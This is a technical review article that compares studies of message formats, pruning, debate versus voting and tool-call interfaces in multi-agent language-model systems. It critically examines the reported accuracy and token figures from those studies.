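On the pipeline tasks, PACT scored 5.7 points higher than free prose and used 42% fewer tokens. Chain of Agents, whose agents still write prose, achieved two-thirds of the score gain and most of the token savings. Much of PACT's advantage may therefore come from not making agents reread the whole conversation, which a developer can arrange without a schema.

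The 5.7-point lead is also uncertain because about 85% of it comes from the 60 AIME problems. PACT led by 7.1 and 12.3 points on the two AIME sets, but by only 2.8 on GPQA Diamond and 0.6 on the 1,000 OpenBookQA questions. Huang and colleagues ran each AIME problem eight times, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

The split-evidence results are statistically much firmer because they come from 7,405 HotpotQA questions. PACT beat free prose by 10 to 12 points at all three model sizes. It beat Chain of Agents by 1.3 points with the 8B model, 2.0 with the 14B model and 7.3 with the 32B model.

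Huang and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of compact messages. The pipeline results fit this conclusion: PACT's average rose from 69.5% with the 8B model to 73.7% with the 32B model, while its token use fell by 21%. But with split evidence, PACT's HotpotQA score fell from 69.9 with the 8B model to 61.5 with the 32B model, and all three prose designs also scored lower. The paper does not discuss this decline. Larger models may have written longer answers, which would lower F1 even when the answers were correct.

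The free-prose team is also an unusually wasteful baseline because it forwards each agent's private reasoning. In the paper's illustration of the magazine question, the free-prose message takes about 480 tokens and the PACT message about 40. Nearly all of that twelvefold reduction comes from removing the reasoning, since the part of the free-prose message addressed to the partner is only 51 words long, compared with 37 words for the PACT message. A developer whose framework already keeps reasoning private would save far less by adding the three fields.

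### What each field contributes

To find out which fields mattered, Huang and colleagues removed them one at a time on HotpotQA with the 8B model.

| Fields in the message | F1 | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| ACTION, STATE and RESULT | 69.9 | 6,704 |
| STATE and RESULT | 64.9 | 6,826 |
| ACTION and RESULT | 65.2 | 6,741 |
| RESULT only | 64.3 | 7,571 |

Removing either ACTION or STATE lowered the score by about five points, and removing both lowered it only slightly more. So a request without evidence, or evidence without a request, seems almost as unhelpful as a bare result. Although messages with only RESULT were the most restricted, the team used 13% more tokens with them.

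With any field missing, PACT also scored below Chain of Agents (68.6) and debate (69.6) on this benchmark. A single field can therefore determine whether a structured team beats a prose team. Huang and colleagues chose these fields after studying the five policies on the same six benchmarks they later used to test PACT. A developer writing a schema for a new task without such a study might well leave out something important.

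### PACT in coding programs

The coding tests are fairer in this respect, because Huang and colleagues had not designed PACT for them. Before each tool call, the model had to write a short summary of the action required, the state it had observed and the effect it planned. A program then deleted everything from the earlier turns except these summaries, the tool calls and the tools' results.

With PACT, OpenHands solved 18 more tasks out of 500. That gain would be statistically significant if the two versions had different outcomes on fewer than about 84 tasks, but the paper doesn't report how often they differed. SWE-agent solved seven fewer tasks with PACT. Across both programs, the restricted versions solved 236 tasks and the originals 225, so there is no sign that the restriction reduced performance.

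The token savings differed much more. PACT nearly halved SWE-agent's tokens per solved task, but reduced OpenHands's only from 3.82 million to 3.43 million. OpenHands solved 97 tasks without PACT and 115 with it, so its total use rose about 6%, from about 371 million tokens to 394 million, even though it used fewer tokens per solved task.

All these results come from Qwen3 models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the coding tests used only the 14B version. The researchers who ran these tests also designed the winning format and set up the competing designs.

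### Prompt tuning can change which format wins

PACT's prompts and those of its rivals received different amounts of revision, so some of the differences may reflect the prompts. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) is one of the few studies that can show how much this matters. It tested three message formats before and after an automatic program improved every agent's prompt.

In the free-form version, agents wrote whatever they liked. In the semi-structured version, they wrote prose in labelled slots for their status, evidence, confidence and next step. The structured version used a JSON-style report with similar slots. Bai and Shi describe its values as coming from a fixed set of options, but in their printed example the summary and the evidence are ordinary sentences, so the format was probably less restrictive than they describe.

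Bai and Shi ran four team designs on HotpotQA and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Every agent was Qwen3.5-9B with its thinking mode off. A language model wrote the starting prompts from a template, and Bai and Shi then used two optimizers to try to improve them. GEPA has a larger model read transcripts of the team's work and rewrite one agent's prompt at a time. MIPRO searches over combinations of new instructions and worked examples. Each optimizer had 25 tasks for practice and 25 for choosing between prompts, and the original prompts stayed unless the new ones did better on the second set.

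The first three rows of the table give their averages over all four designs. The other rows split those averages between the "independent" teams, whose agents vote without writing to one another, and the three designs in which agents exchange messages.

| Teams | Prompts | Free-form | Semi-structured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four designs | Original | 21.1% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| All four designs | After GEPA | 22.8% | 21.0% | 22.1% |
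| All four designs | After MIPRO | 21.3% | 23.4% | 24.1% |
| Independent (no messages) | Original | 22.0% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
| Independent (no messages) | After GEPA | 27.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Independent (no messages) | After MIPRO | 24.0% | 26.5% | 20.5% |
| Three designs with messages | Original | 20.8% | 18.8% | 18.2% |
| Three designs with messages | After GEPA | 21.3% | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| Three designs with messages | After MIPRO | 20.3% | 22.3% | 25.3% |

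With the original prompts, the structured format scored 3.2 points lower than free-form messages. After prompt optimization with GEPA, the gap was 0.6 points, and after MIPRO the structured format was 2.9 points ahead. Bai and Shi set out to measure how much prompt optimization helps, and report only that it helps more when messages are more structured. They suggest that a shared structure makes it easier for an improvement in one agent's work to reach the others. The structured format's lower initial score may have been due to the prompts, but this is an inference from the table that Bai and Shi do not report.

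The independent teams' results cast doubt on both interpretations. Their agents exchange no messages, so the format can't have affected communication. Yet with the original prompts, these teams lost 5.0 points under the structured format, compared with 2.7 for the communicating teams. Chance may explain this, or the prompts may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have lost accuracy by writing their reports in a fixed format, as several small open models did in Lee and colleagues' tests.

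### How large the sampling error is

Bai and Shi don't state how many test questions they used, but it was probably 100 for HotpotQA and 50 for LiveCodeBench, because every HotpotQA score is a whole percentage and every LiveCodeBench score is an even one. If those numbers are right, each HotpotQA score has a standard error of about 4 points and each LiveCodeBench score about 5.

Each average over all four designs combines eight scores. If the errors were independent, the gap between two such averages would have a standard error of about 2.3 points and a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Using the same questions for each format would make the comparison more precise, perhaps reducing the margin to 3 points. The original gap of 3.2 points is therefore at best barely distinguishable from chance, and so is the reversal after MIPRO.

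That reversal also depends heavily on one team's result. The score of the decentralized team, in which every agent writes to every other, rose from 28% to 48% on HotpotQA with structured messages and MIPRO. Without this result, the structured format's lead after MIPRO shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.1.

Scores also varied between experiments. The same kind of decentralized team scored 20% on HotpotQA in Bai and Shi's comparison of team designs, but 25% to 29% in their format test, depending on the format. They don't say which message format the first comparison used, but none of the three formats tested reproduced the 20% score. All of these experiments used a single random seed.

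Some of the improvement may not involve communication. HotpotQA counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation. In one prompt, the optimizer added an instruction to write "Cincinnati metropolitan area" rather than "Cincinnati", so that the answer would match. A format that encouraged agents to give short or incomplete names would lose points under the original prompts and regain them after such a change, even if the messages had carried the right facts throughout.

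Even so, the experiment shows why a comparison using a single set of prompts is unreliable. Revising the prompts changed the gap between free-form and structured messages by 2.6 points with one optimizer and 6.1 with the other, changes at least about as large as the original gap. Accuracy changed even more for individual teams. An independent team working on mathematics problems fell from 76% to 60% when GEPA rewrote its prompts. Bai and Shi report no token counts for the format test, so it can't show how accurate teams would be with each format on the same token budget.

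### How much the messages contribute

A message format can do little harm to a team that barely needs messages. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) therefore compares every kind of message with a control in which the receiver revises its answer without a message. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake the benefit of a second attempt for the benefit of communication.

Bai and Shi did not run that control, but they answered a similar question by comparing five designs for four-agent teams on nine tasks covering reasoning, coding and tool use.

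| Design | Who reads whose messages | Average, original prompts | Average, after GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No messages | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Independent | No messages, majority vote | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| Sequential | Each agent reads the previous one's output | 58.4% | 58.9% |
| Centralized | A coordinator exchanges messages with each worker | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| Decentralized | Every agent reads every other's messages | 59.0% | 61.3% |

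Four agents that never communicated scored 8.4 points more than one agent, and letting them all write to one another added another 0.7. With the original prompts, most of the team's advantage therefore came from making several attempts. The single agent made only one attempt. The token budgets were not equal, so this result does not contradict Tran and Kiela's finding that one agent can match a team with the same number of tokens.

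Even the 0.7-point difference may not come from the messages. On coding tasks, the decentralized teams ran their solutions against tests and submitted the best one, while Bai and Shi describe the independent teams as using only a majority vote. Testing would help the decentralized teams regardless of what their agents wrote to each other. On the six non-coding tasks, the independent teams averaged 66.7% and the decentralized teams 65.0%.

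The likely reason is that each agent could do the whole task alone. For HotpotQA, for instance, the independent agents could all search Wikipedia and read any article, so none held evidence that the others couldn't get. In Huang and colleagues' split-evidence team, by contrast, each agent had a paragraph that its partner could not see, and the content of the messages made a difference of ten points or more. Results from one kind of team are a poor guide to the other. A developer whose agents all have access to the same files can probably restrict their messages with little loss of performance, but if the agents hold separate data, the developer has to choose the message fields carefully.

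### Tests in AutoGen and with frontier models

AutoGen would suit a comparison of message formats because its agents write to one another in prose by default. Bai and Shi used it for some of their centralized teams but ran their format test in another framework, LangGraph. Wu and colleagues, who introduced AutoGen, varied the number of agents and the rule for choosing the next speaker in their pilot study, but not the message format.

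In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) compared a two-agent AutoGen team with a team that had a message budget and could take only a short list of actions, such as "plan", "test" and "repair". The restricted team passed 74.6% of its coding tests in an average of 8.6 turns, compared with 68.1% in 11.3 turns for the AutoGen team.

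However, Qiu and colleagues had also trained the restricted team with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good results and penalized redundant messages. When they removed that penalty, the team's score on writing tasks fell from 98.7% to 96.1% and it took more turns, so the training accounted for part of the advantage. They did not test the restricted interface without training, or train a team that could write freely.

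A limited literature search found no benchmark study that changed only the message format within AutoGen, and none that did so with the leading closed models of 2025 or 2026, though such studies may exist. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) includes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it compares formats for tool calls rather than for messages between agents. The largest open-weight model in a comparison of message formats is GLM-5.2, which Kostromin and colleagues tested only on routing. The nearest result for a frontier model is from Liu's games with hidden rules, where laying out the notes as a ledger did not help GPT-6.1 Sol.

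## Experiments with fewer messages, shorter messages or none

The comparisons above mostly changed the form of messages. A developer can instead restrict how many messages agents send, how long the messages are or who reads them. In the extreme case, agents send each other no messages and only vote. In MAS-PromptBench, teams that only voted did nearly as well as teams that exchanged messages. If that result is typical, most limits on the quantity of messages should reduce accuracy only slightly.

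### Removing links between agents

*Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced AgentPrune, an early method for finding messages that a team doesn't need. It treats the team as a graph. Each agent is a node, and a link from one agent to another means that the second reads what the first wrote. Links carry messages either within a round of discussion or from one round to the next.

Every link has a score that determines how likely it is to stay. The method repeatedly samples a version of the team according to these scores, runs it on training questions, and raises the scores of links that appear in successful versions. For example, if teams in which the tester reads the planner's message solve 80% of the questions and teams without that link solve 70%, the link's score goes up. A second term in the objective favors a simple overall pattern of scores (a low-rank matrix). After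 training, the method removes the lowest-scoring links once, and the team keeps the remaining ones for all later questions.

Adding AgentPrune to AutoGen and to GPTSwarm, another framework, reduced their token use by between 28.1% and 72.8%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a pruned team scored about as well as leading designs but cost $5.60 to run, compared with $43.70 for those designs.

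Zhang and colleagues also removed links at random from teams of four GPT-3.5 Turbo agents. Removing 10% to 30% of the links improved performance on MMLU by up to 2.83%. But in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) removed between 5% and 80% of the links at random, 160 times on each of two benchmarks, and most of these removals lowered accuracy. Their teams came from G-Designer, a program that chooses the links for each question, so they probably had fewer useless links to begin with.

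### How much a team can lose

Li and colleagues tested links one at a time instead. For each link, they ran the team five times with it and five times without it. If *Q*(*G*) is the share of correct runs with all links and *Q*(*G* − *e*) the share without link *e*, the link's contribution is

*Q*(*G*) − *Q*(*G* − *e*).

If removing a link takes the team from five correct runs to three, that link contributes 0.4. The researchers combined this value with a smaller weight for links whose removal made the final answers more varied. Testing every link this way takes a lot of computation, so they trained a small neural network on 40 questions per benchmark to predict which links and agents to keep.

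The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and worked on four sets of math word problems, MMLU, and HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions.

| Links removed | Agents removed | Average accuracy | HumanEval | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.63% | 88.40% | – |
| 25% | None | 90.05% | 88.75% | −1.74% |
| 50% | None | 89.77% | 90.62% | −2.23% |
| 75% | None | 90.13% | 89.38% | −5.27% |
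| 25% | 20% | 90.71% | 90.69% | −25.10% |
| 50% | 20% | 89.01% | 86.88% | −23.34% |
| 25% | 40% | 88.71% | 81.88% | −42.63% |

Removing three-quarters of the links did not lower average accuracy, but it saved only about 5% of the tokens, because every agent still had to read the task and write out its own reasoning. The large savings came from removing agents. On short questions like these, other agents' messages seem to account for a small share of the tokens, unlike in a long group chat.

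Accuracy began to fall when more agents were removed, or when removing agents was combined with deeper cuts to the links between them. With 40% of the agents gone, average accuracy fell by 0.92 points. The entire loss came from HumanEval, where accuracy dropped by 6.52 points, or about eight of the 124 problems. The other five benchmarks averaged 90.08%, slightly more than the 89.87% they had reached with the full team. Li and colleagues suggest that agents on a programming task have complementary roles, such as writing code and checking it, so losing one does more harm. A restriction that is safe for arithmetic may therefore be too strict for code.

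The best result, 90.71%, is somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues chose that setting using the same test results, and the average gives 124 programming problems as much weight as 1,319 problems from GSM8K. If every question counts equally, the gain shrinks from 1.1 points to about 0.5. More convincingly, they applied the setting unchanged to teams from three other topology programs, including AgentPrune, and average accuracy rose by 0.44 to 0.58 points while token use fell by 20.1% to 25.6%. Moderate pruning thus appears harmless on these tasks, though it is unclear whether it improves accuracy.

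### Sending only part of each message

Cutting a link discards everything that would have passed through it, including anything the receiver needed. *BANDMAS* (Dong and Lin, 2026) instead selects parts of messages to pass on. Several reader agents each study one source and write a short JSON message with four fields: claim, evidence, uncertainty and request. A program splits each message into packets, normally one per field, and passes on only as many as fit under a cap in bytes. A final agent answers the question from the packets it receives.

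To learn which packets are worth sending, Dong and Lin replayed practice tasks with different packets. Let *U* be the average of the final agent's scores for its answer and its evidence. The value of packet *p* is

Δ(*p*) = ½ [*U*(*p* alone) − *U*(no packets)] + ½ [*U*(all packets) − *U*(all except *p*)].

The two halves cover different cases. If two readers report the same date, removing either report changes nothing, so the second half is zero for both. The first half still gives both credit, because either report alone would have been enough.

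These replays need the correct answers, which a working system doesn't have. BANDMAS therefore estimates a packet's value from features such as its type, size and position, and adds packets in order of estimated value as long as they fit.

Dong and Lin tabulate results for one byte cap per benchmark, set as a share of the full messages' size. In SciFact, agents judge whether a scientific claim is supported, and they are scored on accuracy. HotpotQA and FanOutQA are scored on F1, and the evidence in FanOutQA is spread across more sources than in HotpotQA. All agents ran on Qwen3-4B.

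| Benchmark | Cap | All packets sent | BANDMAS | AgentPrune (adapted) | Chosen by word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 50% | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.640 | 0.425 |
| HotpotQA | 25% | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.245 | 0.134 |
| FanOutQA | 50% | 0.219 | 0.234 | 0.113 | 0.116 |

BANDMAS used 53% to 77% fewer bytes than sending everything and lost no accuracy on average. Its small lead on FanOutQA is weak evidence of an improvement, because the score had a standard deviation of 0.047 across three splits of the data. The differences between methods under the same cap were larger. Choosing packets by how well their words matched the task lost about a third of the score on SciFact and about half on the other two. AgentPrune also lost about half on FanOutQA, but Dong and Lin ran a version adapted to their packets, not the original program.

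In the replays, 51% to 59% of packets made no difference to the result and 6% to 14% made it worse, so the program could cut many packets without harming the result, provided it chose the right ones.

The four fields may have contributed more to BANDMAS's scores than the estimates of value did. In a separate test, Dong and Lin used a simple word-matching selector under the same caps and changed only how they divided the messages. Packets that followed the four fields scored 0.679, 0.275 and 0.238 on the three benchmarks, almost the same as BANDMAS. Single sentences scored 0.425, 0.167 and 0.040, and whole messages scored slightly lower. Whole messages often didn't fit in the space left, and splitting by sentence could separate a claim from its evidence. The good scores for word matching here are hard to reconcile with the poor ones in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

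Tighter restrictions eventually lowered accuracy. An adaptive version of BANDMAS holds back more packets when the network is busy. With simulated traffic at 150% of capacity, its scores fell to 0.618 on SciFact and 0.200 on FanOutQA, although the slowest responses arrived sooner.

Dropping messages would save little money in this experiment. The final agent read at most about 230 tokens of messages even when it received all of them, and the readers had already written the packets that the program discarded. Response time fell by only 1% to 11%. The full messages were already short and structured, so the experiment does not measure the loss relative to free-form prose.

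To save on writing as well, a developer has to make the agents themselves write less. *Optima* (2024) trains agents to both succeed at the task and communicate efficiently. It explores alternative conversations with a form of tree search and uses them as training data for direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. The trained teams did better than debate, and better than single models that reasoned step by step or chose among several of their own answers by vote. Those methods use prompting and repeated sampling, so part of the lead may come from the training rather than from shorter messages. The results for Qiu and colleagues' trained team have the same problem.

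### Debate against a vote without messages

In Li and colleagues' experiment, a single agent that answered each question several times and took the most common answer averaged 88.76%, less than one percentage point below the full G-Designer team, so the messages that pruning removed may never have contributed much.

In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), five agents built from the same model answered a question independently. They then voted immediately in one condition and debated for several rounds before voting in the others. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, which cover arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments of which response people prefer.

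| Design | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without messages | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Two rounds, fewer links | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With both models, voting did better than every form of debate. It needed five model calls, while two rounds of debate among all five agents needed 15. Removing some of the links between agents made almost no difference to the debates.

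With Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without arithmetic, the averages are 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate. With Llama, voting leads by at least 2.3 points even without arithmetic. The two methods were about equal on GSM8K with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where voting scored 94.3% and debate 94.0%.

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of points for each possible answer. Suppose every agent has three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After a round, every agent adds one point for each of the five answers it has read, including its own. On average three of those answers are right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 3/5, the same as before. In general, if an agent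 has *S* points in total, gives the right answer with probability *p* and reads *N* answers,

E[new belief] = (*Sp* + *Np*)/(*S* + *N*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. An individual debate can move towards the right answer or away from it, but debate produces no gain on average. Voting does improve accuracy on average. For example, if five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time.

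The proof assumes that agents count answers and give a sound argument no more weight than a bad one. Advocates of debate would dispute that assumption, but individual agents' measured accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, which suggests that these small models weren't much better at recognizing good arguments than the proof assumes. When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any answer that matched the majority, the accuracy of two-round debate rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below voting.

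Debate beat voting in one case. Qwen2.5-7B agents told to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists scored 84.2% on medical questions when they debated and 82.4% when they voted. On school mathematics, agents with a similar mix of roles scored 80.3% with debate and 93.7% with voting.

### Tasks where talking helps and tasks where it hurts

All these questions have short answers that agents can vote on. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied longer tasks that require tools, with nine models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with several team designs, giving each the same tools and the same maximum number of total steps. Three of these designs resemble Bai and Shi's independent, centralized and decentralized teams. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

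| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis benefited most from a team because agents could divide the work. One read news about regulation, another studied company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although the recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could see the inventory.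 The team used up its budget coordinating these three steps.

The teams that talked did better than the independent ones on five benchmarks, which seems to contradict the debate results. But unlike Bai and Shi's, these independent teams had no vote. A program joined their outputs without comparing them, so a wrong answer could go straight into the result. Part of the advantage of talking may come from having the answers checked. On a sixth benchmark, of command-line work, the independent design gained 1.7% while the centralized one lost 19.2%. The command-line and software repair benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences on them mean little.

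Kim and colleagues also tried to predict performance from the properties of each system. The number of messages per reasoning turn had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.585). A formula that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results. Adding the single agent's score and all the coordination measurements, with their interactions, raised this only to 37.3%. The amount of communication therefore predicted performance poorly, and the structure of the task mattered more. Teams also tended to gain less when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks.

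### When each agent knows something different

If a vote without messages does as well as a debate, a developer can forbid messages without losing accuracy. A partial restriction may still reduce accuracy, because a badly designed channel can be worse than none. In Choi and colleagues' test, debate through a central agent scored below a single agent with both models. A more important limit is that all the agents in that test had the same facts. When the facts are split, as in Chu and Shen's connector example, a vote without messages may do no better than guessing.

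*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same software, and neither can see the other's assignment. They work on separate copies and can send each other prose messages at any time. A program then merges their changes and tests both features. The features are compatible, but their reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks, so the agents usually need to coordinate.

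Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that implemented both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts with every model but did not raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that agents sent vague or late messages, left direct questions unanswered, and broke promises about what they would change. The agents also misjudged what their partners were doing, even after clear messages.

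Banning messages would have reduced these pairs' success only slightly, but that does not mean they had nothing useful to tell each other. The single agent did much better, and one of its advantages was knowing about both features.

HiddenBench, introduced by Li, Naito and Shirado in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), isolates this problem with 65 decision tasks. In each task, all the agents know some facts and each agent also knows a private one. They can identify the right choice only by combining these facts. A hiring panel would be in the same position if everyone knew two strengths of candidate A, while each member privately knew a different strength of candidate B. B would be the better candidate, but the panel would choose A if it voted before any discussion.

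*Consilience* (2026) summarizes results in which agents built on 15 models from four families often settled on a wrong answer even though they collectively had enough information. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at pooling information. Groups of people have a similar weakness. In a meta-analysis that *Consilience* cites, they spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already knew than on facts only one member had.

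Agents that are free to write anything may therefore still omit the fact that matters. A restriction could make this omission more likely by leaving no room for the private fact, or less likely by requiring each agent to state it, as PACT's STATE field does. Khatua and colleagues tested only open-ended prose, so it is unknown whether requiring each agent to fill in a field listing the lines of code it plans to change would have helped.

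## Comparisons of typed tool calls, plain language and code

Agents send messages to tools as well as to each other, and tool calls already use a narrow interface by default. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) notes that most major providers have built tool calling around JSON. Researchers have compared JSON tool calls with plain language and with code, in some cases using leading closed models.

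### How a typed tool call works

The developer gives the model a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in prose and a schema for the arguments. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), a tool called get_expenses takes an employee's ID and a quarter of the year. The model reads the definition and writes a call with the tool's name and arguments. A program checks that the arguments fit the schema, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context. The model then calls another tool or answers the user.

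*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) represents a tool call as *c* = ⟨*n*, *args*⟩ and its result as *r* = *e*(*args*), where *n* is the tool's name and *e* is the function the tool runs. Through this interface, the model can choose only *n* and *args*.

The schema check covers a call's form but not its meaning. Anthropic describes a tool for support tickets whose schema limits the priority to four values but accepts any text as the due date. Both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" would pass, even if the ticket system can process only one. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. Many errors in typed calls may therefore come from definitions that leave out information the model needs.

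A model can also name the tool in plain language for a parser to find, or write code that calls it.

| Interface | What the model writes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Typed call | {"name": "get_expenses", "input": {"user_id": "emp_123", "quarter": "Q3"}} | A program checks the arguments and runs the tool |
| Plain language | Employee expenses – YES. Budget limits – NO. | A parser looks for each YES and runs that tool |
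| Code | items = get_expenses("emp_123", "Q3"); print(sum(i["amount"] for i in items)) | An interpreter runs the program and returns what it prints |

### Plain language in place of JSON

Johnson and colleagues prompt the model to think about which tools are relevant, then write the name of every tool followed by YES or NO. A parser runs the tools marked YES, and another model call writes the reply to the user.

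Despite its name, this interface is about as narrow as a typed call. One of the two test scenarios had seven tools, none of which took arguments. Seven yes-or-no answers can express 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and typed calls can select the same 128. The model may write reasoning first, but the parser ignores it. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the syntax, the prompts or the software.

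Johnson and colleagues wrote 32 messages, half to a music venue and half to a mental health service. They gave each message to ten models five times, with two versions of the prompts. An answer counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right tools. Average accuracy was 69.1% with typed calls and 87.5% with plain language, and all ten models did better with plain language.

Differences between the prompts may explain much of this gap. The plain-language prompt made the model reason first and consider every tool by name, whereas the typed prompt let it respond at once. Johnson and colleagues list having to consider every tool as a possible cause, but they did not test a typed prompt with the same instruction. When they had a small model reword the prompts, the advantage of plain language fell from 21.2 to 15.4 points.

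The scoring also penalized models that call tools one at a time. Of the 32 messages, 14 required several tools, and the model had only one turn. A model that waited for each result before calling the next tool would fail all 14 and score at most 56%. In a working agent, the same model might finish the job on its next turn. Johnson and colleagues included only models that could make several calls at once, but they found that messages requiring several tools failed more often in the typed mode.

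Plain language used 905 tokens per trial, compared with 1,319 for typed calls. The reduction came entirely from the input, since the plain-language outputs were longer (342 tokens against 248). According to the paper, the typed version received the tool descriptions twice, in the system prompt and as function definitions, so some of the reduction may come from removing a duplicate that a careful developer would not have sent. The figures also cover only the call that selects the tools. Plain language always needs another call to write the reply, whereas a model with typed calls can reply immediately if no tool is relevant.

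### A replication with different results for the same models

*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* repeated the test in early 2026 with 14 models and 8,560 trials, using the same messages and tools. Plain language again did better, averaging 62.3% against 47.4% for typed calls. It also used fewer tokens, 3.38 million against 4.52 million, but because of missing data it had only 4,160 trials, compared with 4,400 for typed calls. The saving per trial was therefore about 21% rather than 25%, if failed trials used as many tokens as the others.

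The averages agree much better than the results for individual models.

| Model | Typed, original | Plain, original | Typed, replication | Plain, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 87% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% | 18.8% | 61.9% |
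| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 95% | 82.1% | 48.3% |

GPT-5's 1.6-point advantage with plain language is well within the range of chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7 points higher with typed calls, which the replication attributes to training for structured output. But between the two studies, its typed score barely changed while its plain-language score fell by half. Better training for typed calls would not explain this drop on a list of yes-or-no answers. More likely, the replication's parser missed some answers or replies broke off. The data for this model also cover only three of the four conditions in each mode.

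Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. Its typed score fell from 85% to 18.8%. The replication suggests that the connection to the model may be responsible. It sent every model an OpenAI-compatible schema through the same intermediate software, so a program probably had to translate the schema for Claude. Plain language avoids that translation, but Claude's plain-language score also fell by about 32 points, so translation can't explain everything. The original study tested DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b only in plain language, and their scores also fell in the replication, from 94% to 55% for DeepSeek R1 and from 91% to 43% for gpt-oss-120b. Something other than the format must have changed between the studies.

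In the typed mode, Mistral 7B, which has no built-in tool calling, produced an error in all 320 trials, and Qwen3-VL produced one in 307 of 320. A closely related Qwen model had scored 72% with typed calls in the original study, so a fault in the connection again seems likely for Qwen3-VL.

These two models account for 627 of the 755 errors with typed calls. Without them, 128 errors remain, compared with 51 for plain language, a reduction of about 60% instead of the 93% that the replication reports. Excluding the two models from the averages also reduces plain language's lead in accuracy from 14.9 to 9.4 points. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well leaves the lead at 9.2 points, because their extreme results nearly cancel out.

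Integration faults therefore probably explain most of the extreme results and at least a third of the average difference. Developers have to use whatever connection is available, so these faults still matter to them, but they can fix the faults without giving up typed calls.

### Letting the model write a program

Using code changes what a model can request, as well as the format of the request. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which each of the agent's actions is a piece of Python. A program can repeat a call for every item in a list, use one tool's result as another's argument, or call a tool only if a condition is met. The agent sees the output or error message and can then write another program.

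One study compared code with JSON and with text in a fixed layout, using 17 models from 2022 and 2023. On tasks that needed only one tool call, the formats performed fairly similarly. JSON was the best format for five of the nine closed models, and code was best for the other four. JSON was not the best for any of the eight open models.

They then wrote 82 tasks that usually required several calls to several tools, such as planning a trip. On these tasks, code was the best format for seven of the nine closed models, and JSON for only one. The strongest model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, solved 61 tasks (74.4%) with code, 43 (52.4%) with JSON and 44 (53.7%) with text.

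Comparing the two tests helps to separate the effect of syntax from the effect of how much each action can contain. When each action could contain only one call, code's loops and conditions were useless, and code had no consistent advantage over JSON with the closed models. Code did better than JSON when the model could combine calls. The tasks differed in other ways too, but this is good evidence that limiting an interface to single calls reduces performance on work that requires combining them.

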